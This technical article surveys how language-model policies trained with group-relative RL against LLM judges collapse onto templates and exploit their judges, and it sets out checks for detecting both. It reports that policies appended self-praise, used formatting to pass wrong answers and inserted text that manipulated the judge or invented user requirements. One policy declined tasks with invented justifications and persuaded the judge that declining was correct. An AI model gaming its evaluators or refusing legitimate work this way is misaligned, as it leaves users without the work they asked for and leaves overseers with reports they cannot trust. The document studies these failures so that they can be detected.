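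If two trains of thought are equally good, a random ranking favors one or the other by chance. If each such group moves the log-odds between them by 0.2 in a random direction, the typical displacement after 100 groups is 2, which turns an even split into 88 to 12. Nothing in the reward restores the balance, so template collapse, which removes variety in form, can lead to a loss of variety within a prompt through noise alone.

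The judge may also slightly prefer some remaining detail, such as a closing sentence that praises the plan. That sentence rarely decided a comparison while the answers differed in quality and structure. Once the answers are nearly identical, it can decide most comparisons, so answers that include it win more often and the sentence begins to spread quickly. The template can grow piece by piece in this way, with each new piece starting from a smaller preference than the last.

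Choi and colleagues present the amplification as a strength of their method, GOPO, because it enlarges differences that are "small but reliable". After saturation the differences are still small, but there is little reason to think they are reliable. By their own analysis, if the gradients of different answers are uncorrelated, the variance of the update's sampling noise is proportional to the average squared advantage. In groups of eight, GOPO's larger advantages would therefore make that variance 71% higher than it is with standardized scores or percentiles.

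### Standardized scores share part of the problem

Training on raw scores can also produce a constant push toward a template. If a judge scores templated answers higher by a fixed amount on average, that gap stays the same however common the template becomes. GRPO then divides the gap by the spread of the group's scores.

Suppose the scores of both kinds of answer follow normal distributions with equal spread, and the groups are large. If the template wins 60% of comparisons, the gap in advantage between the two kinds is about 0.35, whether advantages are computed from ranks or scores. If it wins 95%, the gap is 1.56 with ranks and between 1.5 and 2.1 with scores, with larger values when the template is very rare or very common. Training on scores can therefore spread a strongly preferred template faster than training on ranks.

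Standardization also magnifies tiny but consistent differences. If the judge gives every templated plan 8.1 and every other plan 8.0, standardizing the scores turns that tenth of a point into a gap of at least 2 standard deviations in any mixed group of eight. A forced strict ranking gives a gap of 1.75.

Scores work better than ranks after saturation because they can tie. Suppose the judge gives each of eight near-identical plans a 9 with probability 0.9 and an 8 otherwise. All eight scores agree in 43% of groups, and those groups produce no update. The other 57% still produce full-sized updates from noise. In the most common of these cases, a single plan gets an 8 and receives a normalized advantage of −2.65. If the judge returns finely graded scores, exact ties almost never occur and this protection disappears.

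A ranking judge that is allowed to declare ties has the same protection if it does declare them. Removing the division by the standard deviation would also shrink the remaining updates when the rewards are scores, but not when they are strict percentiles.

### Runs that ended in sameness

The clearest recorded template collapse happened under a pointwise reward. An appendix to *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained against a judge that answered yes or no. The policy came to give the same content-free reply to 94% of 5,000 new questions, and the judge passed about 90% of its outputs.

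Collapse was slower in a study of red teaming, where an attacker looks for requests that make another model misbehave. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) trained the attacker, a language model, with GRPO in groups of 16 and rewarded only successful attacks. In the main run, the most common four-word opening accounted for 7% to 16% of attacks in iterations 7 to 11 and for 83% to 88% in iterations 21 to 24. Across the runs, attacks with the most common opening succeeded only 5 to 16 percentage points more often than other attacks.

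Between iterations 11 and 21, the log-odds of the leading opening rose by at least 0.32 per iteration, each of which contained up to 64 optimizer steps. (Tava identified the most common opening anew each time, so it may not have been the same phrase throughout.)

The advantages followed the pattern the derivation predicts. In iterations 9 to 14, attacks with the common opening had average advantages of +0.07 to +0.28, while the others were only slightly below zero. From iteration 17, the average for attacks with the common opening was near zero, and by iteration 21 the others had fallen as low as −0.18. The reward was success or failure, not a rank, which supports the view that the mechanism applies to group-relative training in general.

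The average distance in meaning between attacks written for the same target fell by 48%, and between attacks for different targets by 41%. Attacks for different targets remained further apart than attacks for the same one, so the outputs still depended on the prompt. Attacks also grew longer, which accounts for part of the narrowing. Tava ran each of the three versions of the experiment once and does not claim a single cause. Halving the learning rate slowed the spread of the most common opening, but it still reached 62% to 77% of attacks.

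Variety can also disappear at stages of training other than reinforcement learning. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, a family of open models with public checkpoints from every stage of training. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a share of the base model's diversity. Fine-tuning means training on example answers, and preference training uses pairs of better and worse answers.

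| Training sequence | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | none | none | −7% | 93% |

A policy can therefore be narrow before it receives a ranked reward, and anyone who measures diversity only at the end may attribute the loss of diversity to the wrong stage. The averages also don't hold for every task. On grade-school mathematics, for example, the reinforcement learning stage of the Instruct sequence removed 37% of the base model's diversity.

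Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following explicit instructions, but only 38% remained on a programming test.

The paper's creative-writing results are the most relevant to the concern about judges. The base model's 16 stories per prompt amounted to about 6.9 distinct ones, and those of the fully trained Think and Instruct models to about 2.6. Yet a language-model judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The individual stories were better, and comparing two stories at a time could not show that the rest were much the same. The counts of distinct stories measure variety within a prompt, but the paper also cites earlier work in which training on human feedback reduced variety across prompts.

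### Whether ranking itself is to blame

No known experiment isolates ranking as the cause of a template collapse, and the nearest comparisons point in different directions.

In a preliminary test in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a judge chose the better of two solutions, and the winner received a reward of 1 and the loser 0. The policy learned to exploit this judge faster than the policy in a judgment-matched baseline, where the judge saw one solution at a time. The paper attributes this to comparison training the policy more efficiently toward whatever the judge prefers, including things other than correctness. It does not report that the outputs converged on a template, but it also did not examine them in detail.

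*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest case with a true percentile reward. The policy learned a manipulative way of writing that earned high rewards from the judge, but a policy trained on pointwise scores did much the same.

*You Only Judge Once* (2026), by contrast, offers evidence in favor of comparing answers within a group. It trained a model to answer questions about images and video, sampling four answers at a time and scoring them with learned reward models instead of a language-model judge. With a reward model that read all four answers together, the validation reward rose steadily, and the trained model's win rate on the WildVision benchmark rose from 54.6% to 60.2%. With one that scored each answer separately, the best of several configurations reached only 55.8%, and its validation reward didn't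 rise steadily. The first reward model returned scores, not ranks, so the experiment didn't test percentile rewards, and a higher win rate doesn't rule out collapse onto a template.

A direct test would be to train the same starting policy several times on percentile rewards and several times on standardized scores, with the same prompts and judge, and compare how often answers to unrelated prompts share an opening or an outline. Adding a percentile reward that allows ties would show how much of any difference comes from forcing an order on nearly identical answers.

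## How the policy learns to exploit the judge

Templates spread because the judge ranks them higher, whether or not they help the reader. This is one case of reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. A policy trained on a judge's verdicts learns features that raise an answer's rank without making it better, such as extra length, a confident tone, unrequested additions or claims about the answer's own quality. For example, describing a travel plan as the most convenient route available doesn't make it more convenient.

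### What policies have learned to add

The LessWrong post *Generating the funniest joke with RL according to GPT-4.1* describes a small experiment in which Qwen3-8B was trained with GRPO to write jokes, using GPT-4.1's scores rather than ranks as the reward. When GPT-4.1 rated each joke from 1 to 5, the policy recited well-known jokes. With a longer rubric that also rewarded originality, the policy wrote absurdities and appended little "bonus jokes". GPT-4.1 gave one of these jokes 6 out of 10 for humor and 7 for originality, which the post calls far too generous. A reader suggested ranking the jokes instead, but the post includes no such run.

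*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an accidental case of a policy exploiting its judge on factual questions, where answers are easier to check than taste in jokes. GPT-4o, which had the reference answers, marked the policy's answers as correct or incorrect. In one of 16 runs, the policy's measured accuracy on questions from outside the training data suddenly rose from about 5% to 95%. On a fixed sample of 150 questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the policy's answers as correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. Su doesn't explain why 31.3% is so far below the peak of the training curve. The policy had learned to use headings, bold text, bullet points and sections of supposed context.

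Two further tests show that this was a stable preference for formatting. Grading the same answers five times gave scores between 32% and 34%, so repeated votes would not have corrected the error. Su also had GPT-4o add headings and bullets to the untrained model's answers without changing their content, which raised the share marked correct from 5.3% to 17.3%.

These single verdicts allow a rough estimate of the bias in rankings. Suppose a ranking puts accepted answers above rejected ones and counts a tie as half a win. If the judge accepts one kind of answer with probability a and another with probability b, independently, the first kind wins with probability 1/2 + (a − b)/2. Formatted answers would therefore beat unformatted ones 56% of the time. This seemingly small bias is enough to spread a template.

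Developers of larger systems report similar problems. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) trained a policy to write very long texts, partly using scores from a writing reward model. The policy sometimes adopted stock openings such as "Early morning..." and sophisticated-sounding words because they scored well. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) used a language model trained as a judge, and found that testing the judge for length bias before training the policy often failed to prevent the problem during training. A fixed set of test answers can't contain every kind of answer the policy will later discover.

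A judge can be exploited without reinforcement learning. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimizer rewrote a model's prompt to raise a judge's scores. Every explanation ended up wrapped in boilerplate full of terms the judge rewarded.

### Why a small bias is enough

Suppose eight plans are equally good, four of them sound confident, and the judge ranks a confident plan above a plain one 55% of the time. On average, the confident plans then receive a percentile reward 0.057 higher than the others. Within a single group, chance typically shifts this difference by about 0.25 in either direction, so the confident plans have the higher average reward in only about 59% of groups, counting ties as half. An update that averages over 128 such groups favors the confident plans more than 99% of the time.

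A feature can also spread when it makes answers worse. Suppose the quality of plans within a group has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the judge overrates confident plans by 0.1. Sounding confident lowers real quality by 0.05 because the plan leaves out a warning about a tight connection. The judge still rates the confident plan 0.05 higher on average. If quality follows a normal distribution, the confident plan wins 64% of comparisons. In a more varied group, with a standard deviation of 0.5, it would win only 53%. The same bias therefore has more effect on the rankings as training makes the plans more alike.

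Percentile rewards don't show this loss of quality because their average never changes. Ranking limits the effect of rare, extreme exploits by capping the advantage of a single standout answer, but it doesn't reduce the effect of a judge's slight preference for confident answers.

### Biases planted on purpose

In most training runs, nobody knows all the judge's biases or when the policy begins to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a known bias to a judge. In their test environment, CHERRL, one pointwise judge grades the answer against a rubric, and another adds a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer contains a chosen feature. Both judges are Qwen3.5-27B. The policy, Qwen3-4B, trains on the total with GRPO, while the researchers track the rubric grade separately.

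The experiments tested four features on two datasets, VerInstruct (following instructions) and HealthBench (medical questions). The table gives the step at which exploitation began, which is when the bonus had visibly separated the two rewards and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. The odds ratio covers the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means that good answers contained the feature more often than poor ones did, and a value below 1 means that they contained it less often.

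| Dataset | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Exploitation began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | A fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| VerInstruct | Phrases of blessing | not given | did not occur |
| HealthBench | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
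| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| HealthBench | A fixed format | not given | did not occur |

Within each dataset, the policy found a bias earlier when good answers already tended to contain the feature the judge favored. The paper proposes that training reinforces such a feature along with the good answers, which makes it more common and easier to discover. Six cases can't establish this, and how often the policy already produces the feature probably matters too. The paper suggests that the policy may have ignored two of the biases because it rarely produced those features at the start. This fits the finding by Lyu and colleagues that the first loophole to spread is one the policy already uses and the judge often accepts.

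A larger bonus led the policy to discover a bias sooner but had little effect on how fast the feature spread afterward. For the format bias, the share of high-scoring answers with the feature took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1. The policy's ability to produce the format seems to have limited the speed, since Qwen3-4B produced it in only 66% of attempts even when prompted to use it.

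CHERRL uses scores, but a bonus planted for a particular feature would also affect a ranking. If the grades within a group, before any bonus, follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.25, an answer with the feature outranks one without it 80% of the time when the bonus is 0.3, 92% when it is 0.5 and nearly always when it is 1. In a group of eight that contains both kinds of answer, their average advantages differ by about 1.05, 1.47 and 1.74, respectively. More than tripling the bonus therefore increases the pressure toward the feature by only about two thirds.

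The planted biases also hurt performance. Training with the clean judge raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, clean training raised the score from 31.7 to 33.3, while training with the bonus lowered it to 23.7. But on Arena-Hard, where a judge compares two answers, the self-praising policy from VerInstruct scored higher than the cleanly trained one, 10.5 to 8.5. The paper suggests that the Arena-Hard judge may have shared some of the planted biases.

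### Wrong answers that convince other judges

Changing the judge helps only if the new judge has different weaknesses. Zhou (2026) tested this in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* with grade-school mathematics problems. A Qwen3-4B policy wrote several answers to each problem and judged each one itself, giving a pointwise verdict of accept or reject without seeing the correct answer. The policy then learned from pairs of answers through direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the accepted answer in a pair more likely and the rejected one less likely.

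Zhou compared the judge's verdicts with a "hidden anchor", a check against the correct answers that plays no part in training. This anchor is unrelated to the anchors used in rankings. After two rounds of training, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20.

Other judges also accepted more of the trained policy's wrong answers. The table shows their acceptance rates before and after one training run. The last two columns estimate how often a ranking based on these verdicts would put a correct answer above a wrong one, using the formula used above for formatted answers.

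| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before | After | Correct ranked above wrong, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65% | 91% | 66% | 53% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% | 68% | 55% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 69% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 64% | 54% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 60% | 53% |

After training, ranking by these verdicts would therefore be little better than chance. A judge that reads a correct and a wrong answer side by side might notice the difference more often, but Zhou did not test this.

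The wrong answers had become slightly shorter and contained clean-looking but faulty arithmetic, so a penalty for length or formatting would not have caught them. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of answers the judge accepted, the inflation disappeared, which suggests that the judge caused it, not DPO. In a repeat with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the judge's pass rate rose without a gain in accuracy in three of five runs, so exploitation of a weak judge is likely but not certain.

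The low accuracy was partly deliberate. Zhou had the policy answer in a short format that suppressed its reasoning, which left many wrong answers for the judge to accept. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the policy's accuracy can be no larger than the share of wrong answers. When the policy was allowed to reason, it began with 84% accuracy, and the gap after training was 0.09, compared with 0.74 in the main experiment.

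According to Zhou, a judge that looks at an answer assesses whether it seems right, and this impression influences any attempt to check it. Qwen3-4B still accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to recalculate, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two. A travel plan or an essay has no single correct answer for the judge to write down first, so on open-ended tasks the judge may have only an impression of quality to rely on.

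### Training judges to imitate a stronger one

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues studied whether judges that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict train better policies on such open-ended tasks. They treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard and had it score answers from 0 to 9. They then trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce those scores, using about 164,000 examples. Some of these smaller judges returned only a score, while others also learned to imitate the large model's written reasoning.

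The smaller judges then supplied pointwise rewards to train three policies with GRPO, in groups of eight, for up to 1,200 steps. The gold-standard judge graded the results on 1,000 new prompts but was not used directly in this training.

The judges without reasoning led to plain reward hacking. Most policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from the gold-standard judge fell. Larger judges delayed the fall without preventing it. KL penalties with weights from 0.001 to 0.1 didn't prevent it either.

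Agreement with the gold standard did not predict which judges the policies would exploit. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning, aided by rubrics from gpt-oss-120b, reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.90, compared with 0.86 for the 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning. Yet policies trained with the larger judge ended up reward hacking, while those trained with the smaller one earned increasingly high scores from the gold-standard judge.

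The Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge earned those high scores without giving better answers. Its scores rose slowly at first, then much faster from somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000. The policy had found one form of response that scored well on almost any request. It declined the task, invented a justification and added text to persuade the judge that declining was correct. Liu and colleagues found this strategy throughout the roughly 100 outputs they inspected. The gold-standard judge's instructions already required it to penalize attempts at manipulation, and rewriting them several times did not help.

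This is both template collapse and reward hacking. It also shows that a weakness found when a judge scores responses can be exploited when a judge compares them. On the creative-writing part of the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compared the policy's responses with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the policy scored 89.6%. Of the 28 existing models in the comparison, only OpenAI's o3 scored higher, at 92.4%. On the benchmark's harder prompts, which include programming and mathematics, the policy scored only 39.1%. The other two policies, trained from Qwen models, scored lower on the benchmark.

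Reasoning alone doesn't explain the difference between the judges. Judges that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, without imitating the gold standard's written reasoning, again led to plain reward hacking. So did judges that imitated very short reasoning, about 43 tokens on average, whereas the judges that led to the high scores wrote nearly 1,000 tokens.

A likely explanation is that a judge that imitates the gold standard more closely also reproduces its weaknesses, so policies that exploit the judge also exploit the gold standard. If so, gpt-oss-120b was not an independent check on these policies, because their judges had learned from it.

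### The same experiment with percentile rewards

Liu and colleagues also trained judges to compare two responses and rewarded the policy by percentile rank based on the judges' verdicts. Because the average reward can't show progress, they monitored training by comparing the policy with GPT-4o.

The experiment was smaller than the one with scores, because judging every pair made training about six times slower. It used Llama-3.1-8B as the policy and two versions of Qwen3-8B as the judge. The version without reasoning agreed with the gold-standard judge on 90.0% of test pairs, and the version with reasoning on 94.8%.

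As with pointwise scores, training with the judge without reasoning led to severe reward hacking, while training with the judge with reasoning led to a policy that the gold-standard judge rated highly. The table compares that policy's results on Arena-Hard-V2 with those of the Llama policy trained on pointwise scores. The adjusted results use the benchmark's statistical correction for style.

| Training reward | Creative writing, adjusted | Hard prompts, adjusted | Creative writing, unadjusted | Hard prompts, unadjusted |
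|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scores (4B judge) | 89.6% | 39.1% | 85.6% | 34.4% |
| Percentile rewards (8B judge) | 90.8% | 86.2% | 99.2% | 97.2% |

The policy trained on percentile rewards also learned to manipulate the judge. Its responses included text meant to disrupt the judge's reading of the prompt, repeated praise of their own quality, and extra requirements that the user had never stated. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as genuine, and the other response in the comparison did not meet them.

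Text that manipulates the judge matters especially for rankings. A judge that scores one response at a time can overrate it, but the other responses keep their scores. When the judge sees several responses at once, text in one can also change how it evaluates the others, so a policy can gain by making the other responses in the group look worse.

The experiment shows that percentile rewards do not prevent reward hacking, even with a judge that agrees with its gold standard on almost 95% of pairs. The table doesn't show that percentile rewards caused the more effective manipulation, because the two judges also differed in size and each result comes from one policy.

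### Whether comparisons make judges easier to mislead

Researchers who propose ranking methods generally expect comparisons to make judges harder to exploit. Zhang and colleagues argue that pointwise scores mix quality with noise, including a preference for length, and that comparisons are more stable. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang and colleagues go further and call rewards based on win rates "intrinsically robust to small biases".

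Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found the opposite. They tested judges without training a policy. They recorded which answer the judge preferred in pairs from MT-Bench, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more complex or more flattering, with instructions to leave the facts unchanged. Rewriting reversed about 35% of preferences when the judge compared the two answers, but only 9% when the judge scored each from 1 to 7. Results were similar for four judges from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The judges saw each pair in both orders, so position bias is unlikely to explain the difference.

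A second test used pairs of answers that software had confirmed followed formatting instructions equally well. One answer in each pair had an irrelevant feature, such as an assertive tone. The judges' scores tied in 85% to 93% of pairs, but their direct comparisons tied in only 2% to 7%, even though they could declare a tie. In a third test, the assertive answer broke some of the instructions. Direct comparisons became much less accurate, especially when that answer broke only one or two of three instructions, while scores remained about as accurate as before.

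Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Comparative Trap* that comparing answers strengthens judges' preference for long and authoritative-sounding text. They attribute this to how easily superficial differences influence a judge when it sees two answers side by side.

The gap between 35% and 9% probably overstates how much protection scores offer in training. An assertive tone often leaves a score on a seven-point scale unchanged, partly because the scale is too coarse to register small differences, including real improvements. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by using the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. Such scores rarely tie, and GRPO enlarges even small differences between them. The policies trained on these scores still exploited the pointwise judges. The judges that Tripathi and colleagues tested also gave verdicts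 without first writing out their reasoning. Newer judges that write out their reasoning first may be harder to distract.

Neither study tested listwise rankings for this kind of bias. But Tripathi and colleagues found that when Llama 3 judges ranked three answers, replacing one reversed the order of the other two in 7% to 17% of cases. A distracting feature in one answer could therefore affect the order of the rest.

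Several training experiments favor judges that compare texts, though none changes only the form of judgment. *Writing-Zero* (2025) gives the clearest figures. A policy trained with a scalar reward model appended explanations and praise of its own writing that averaged 417 in length, compared with 58 for a policy trained with a judge that compared texts. The first policy's responses were also longer overall, at 1,872 against 1,292. But the two policies differed in both reward model and training algorithm, and *Writing-Zero* compares each text with one reference from the group instead of ranking the whole group.

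The evidence from images and video has similar limits. The images from Wang and colleagues' policy scored higher on three quality measures not used in training, and lacked the dark or oversaturated look of images from policies trained on pointwise scores. But the model that compared images was not one of the models that scored them. In *ReinDriveGen* (2026), rewards based on win rates produced more realistic vehicles in driving videos than rewards based on scores, but this result rests on a visual comparison of examples.

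*A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) reports that pairwise comparisons reduced reward hacking in training a 70-billion-parameter language model. Its judge compares each response with a correct reference answer. A judge that only ranks responses within a group lacks that information, so the result may not hold for percentile rewards.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating noise and bias as the same problem. Comparing answers can reduce random errors because the judge no longer has to place each answer on an absolute scale. But a preference for length favors the same answers every time, and comparison makes small differences easier to see, including differences in length and tone that should not count. Whether comparison helps depends on how the answers in the group differ. If one travel plan misses the last train and another doesn't, a comparison is likely to expose the mistake.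 If all eight plans use the same trains, the judge may have little left to compare except tone and length.

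## Checks that reveal collapse and judge exploitation

A policy trained on percentile rewards can settle on one outline, or learn to exploit the judge, without any visible change in the curves that training software usually plots. Other checks can detect both problems. The easiest use only the training rollouts, while the hardest need extra judges or human readers, so it makes sense to start with the easiest.

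### Two curves that mislead

The mean percentile reward stays at 0.5 because every comparison produces exactly one win. If the mean changes, the likely cause is a bug, such as counting ties as losses.

Entropy, the other usual curve, measures how unpredictable the policy's next word is. It falls when repeated answers to one prompt become alike, but it can't show whether answers to different prompts do. *RAGEN-2*, which studies the reasoning that agents write before they act, explains this with an identity from information theory:

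$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

Let X be the prompt and Z the reasoning. H(Z) is the variety of reasoning across all prompts, and H(Z | X) is the variety within a single prompt. The mutual information I(X;Z) is how much a piece of reasoning reveals about its prompt. *RAGEN-2* defines template collapse as low mutual information combined with high entropy within each prompt. It defines low-entropy collapse as reasoning that is nearly the same every time and for every prompt. Entropy curves estimate H(Z | X), so they can warn only of low-entropy collapse.

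### Matching each answer to its prompt

To estimate mutual information, *RAGEN-2* tests how well each piece of reasoning can be matched to its own prompt. The test works as follows:

1. Take P prompts and several rollouts for each.
2. Have the policy compute how probable each rollout's text would be after each of the P prompts.
3. Match the text to the prompt that makes it most probable.
4. Count the share of correct matches.

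If the text no longer depends on the prompt, this share falls to the chance level of 1/P, or 1.56% for 64 prompts. The test needs no second model. According to the paper, it also needs no extra inference pass, but training normally scores a text only after its own prompt. With 8 prompts and 16 rollouts each, the test takes 1,024 scorings, 896 of them new.

Suppose the policy writes one answer to each of four travel requests. The table gives invented log-probabilities for the complete answers, where values closer to zero mean more probable text.

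| Before collapse: answer written for | Tianjin trip | Week by the sea | Luggage lockers | Museum day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianjin trip | **−120** | −171 | −158 | −163 |
| Week by the sea | −176 | **−131** | −182 | −169 |
| Luggage lockers | −64 | −79 | **−41** | −73 |
| Museum day | −155 | −160 | −162 | **−118** |

The highest number in each row, in bold, belongs to the answer's own prompt, so all four matches are correct. After collapse, the policy gives every request the same vague plan with small variations:

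| After collapse: answer written for | Tianjin trip | Week by the sea | Luggage lockers | Museum day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianjin trip | −90.3 | **−90.1** | −90.8 | −90.4 |
| Week by the sea | −92.0 | **−91.6** | −92.5 | −91.9 |
| Luggage lockers | −88.9 | **−88.7** | −89.2 | −88.8 |
| Museum day | −91.2 | **−91.1** | −91.7 | −91.3 |

All four answers now match the week by the sea, so only one match is correct, which is the chance level.

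*RAGEN-2* also uses a continuous measure that compares an answer's probability after its own prompt with its average probability over all prompts. In this example, the mean difference in log units falls from 1.39, the maximum for four prompts, to 0.03. It can reveal a decline while most matches are still correct.

*RAGEN-2* trained small models on seven tasks, from box-pushing puzzles to web shopping, with rewards computed by programs rather than a judge. Without countermeasures, matching accuracy fell before task success did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different settings, the best measure of mutual information had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for the entropy measures.

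Matching is therefore the better signal, but 0.39 is only a moderate correlation, and some runs on the box puzzle Sokoban don't follow it. In one set of experiments, the run with the highest peak success rate, 45%, had a matching accuracy of only 36%. Another run had an accuracy of 91% but never solved more than 16% of the puzzles. The test only shows whether the text depends on the prompt and doesn't measure its quality.

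Final answers need a stricter version of the test, because a plan that mentions Tianjin is easy to match to the Tianjin request even if the policy gives every traveler the same table, three options and packing list. One solution is to remove names and details and match only the outlines, using prompts that call for different forms, such as a trip plan, a short factual answer and a letter. Some sharing of outlines is normal, so the result should be compared with a baseline from the policy before training. An even easier check is to count how many answers to unrelated prompts share their first four words, as Tava did for attack prompts.

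Measures that use the policy itself as the scorer are also hard to compare across checkpoints, because the policy changes during training. An appendix to *RAGEN-2* defines the same measures with a fixed language model as the scorer, which makes the comparison easier.

### Why a variance filter fails on ranks

*RAGEN-2* attributes template collapse to prompts whose rollouts get nearly equal rewards. The task contributes little to the update on these prompts, but the KL penalty and entropy bonus still act at full strength and push the reasoning in directions unrelated to the prompt. When the researchers sorted prompts by reward variance, the task's part of the gradient grew with the variance, while the part from the penalty and bonus stayed flat.

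They also ranked the prompts by reward variance at every step and trained four Sokoban policies, each on a different quarter. From the highest-variance quarter to the lowest, the policies solved 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0% of the puzzles, and the measure of mutual information fell from 0.95 to 0.73.

The proposed filter ranks prompts by reward variance and trains only on the fewest top prompts that together hold, for example, 90% of the total variance. With GRPO, this raised peak success on Sokoban from 12.1% to 21.1% but lowered it on FrozenLake, a navigation task, from 70.9% to 67.9%. The filter works only if variance differs enough between prompts. In two Sokoban settings where the standard deviation of reward variance across prompts exceeded its mean, filtering improved performance by 3.2 and 4.6 points. In a FrozenLake setting where the ratio of standard deviation to mean was 0.33,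 performance fell by 5 points with filtering.

For strict percentile rewards, that ratio is always zero, because every group of the same size has the same reward variance V (0.107 for groups of eight). With eight prompts, any seven account for only 87.5% of the total variance, so the filter keeps all eight. With 32 prompts, it keeps 29 and drops three arbitrary ones. If the judge can declare ties, variance differs between prompts again, and the filter can at least remove groups in which all answers tie.

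The explanation for collapse also has to change, because with strict ranks, noise in the ranking rather than the KL penalty drives the update when answers are nearly identical.

### Agreement between repeated rankings

What still differs between groups is how much of the order would survive a second ranking. Suppose the judge ranks the same eight answers twice, each time in a new random order. An answer's percentile reward can be split into its average over many such rankings, m, and noise that changes each time. Because the total variance V is fixed,

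$$V = \mathrm{Var}(m) + \text{noise variance}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{correlation of two rankings}] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(m)}{V}$$

The expected rank correlation between the two rankings is therefore the share of the reward's variance that is not noise. A group's order is stable when the correlation is near 1 and mostly noise when it is near 0. Shuffling the answers between rankings matters because a judge that favors the first answer would otherwise favor the same answer twice, and its position bias would look like agreement.

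Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, measured agreement between runs with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair, 0 on average for unrelated rankings and −1 if one reverses the other. Two rankings of eight answers that disagree on 7 of the 28 pairs have a tau of 0.5. Two random rankings reach that value about 5% of the time, so a single repetition gives only a rough estimate of agreement for any one group. The average over 128 groups is far more precise, with a standard error of about 0.03 for random rankings. Ranking a sample of groups twice every 20 steps or so is enough to follow the trend without doubling the amount of judging.

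Counting cycles in the judge's preferences can't replace this check. A judge that returned a random order each time would produce no cycles within a ranking, but its rankings would be useless. When Pokharel and colleagues had three models prioritize homeless households and emergency patients, the Llama model had the fewest cycles, but the Qwen model's rankings were the most consistent between runs.

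The closest tested filter based on judge disagreement, from Liu and colleagues' *Judging the Judges*, uses pointwise ratings from two judges. It gave an answer the group's mean reward, and so an advantage of zero, whenever the two ratings differed by more than 30% of the scale. This removed about 5% of the answers and raised the trained policy's HealthBench score to 0.347, compared with 0.307 for plain averaging of the two ratings and 0.338 for the better judge alone. An equivalent filter for percentile rewards would drop groups whose repeated rankings disagree, but this result doesn't show that it would work.

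A judge's agreement with itself across repeated judgments doesn't reveal a bias that it repeats every time. In their work on planted biases, Wang and colleagues model a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and repetition reveals only the noise. Still, consistency is some evidence of quality when choosing between judges. *Who can we trust?* (2026) estimated the reliability of several judges from their comparisons, without human labels, and the estimates correlated at 0.72 with how well each judge's rankings of summaries agreed with human rankings.

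### Frozen opponents and held-out judges

Comparing the current policy with a frozen earlier checkpoint measures progress over training, which percentile rewards don't. The training judge can make the comparison on a fixed set of prompts, with the two answers in random order. With 300 prompts, a win rate between about 44% and 56% could be due to chance. The opponents should always include the starting policy, because a policy can beat its recent versions without beating the original. A rising win rate shows only that the policy is moving toward what this judge prefers.

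A held-out judge helps show whether answers are improving as the training judge's scores rise. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) graded a policy every 20 steps with its training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much. On a medical benchmark outside the training data, both scores rose at first. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On a science benchmark, Claude's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

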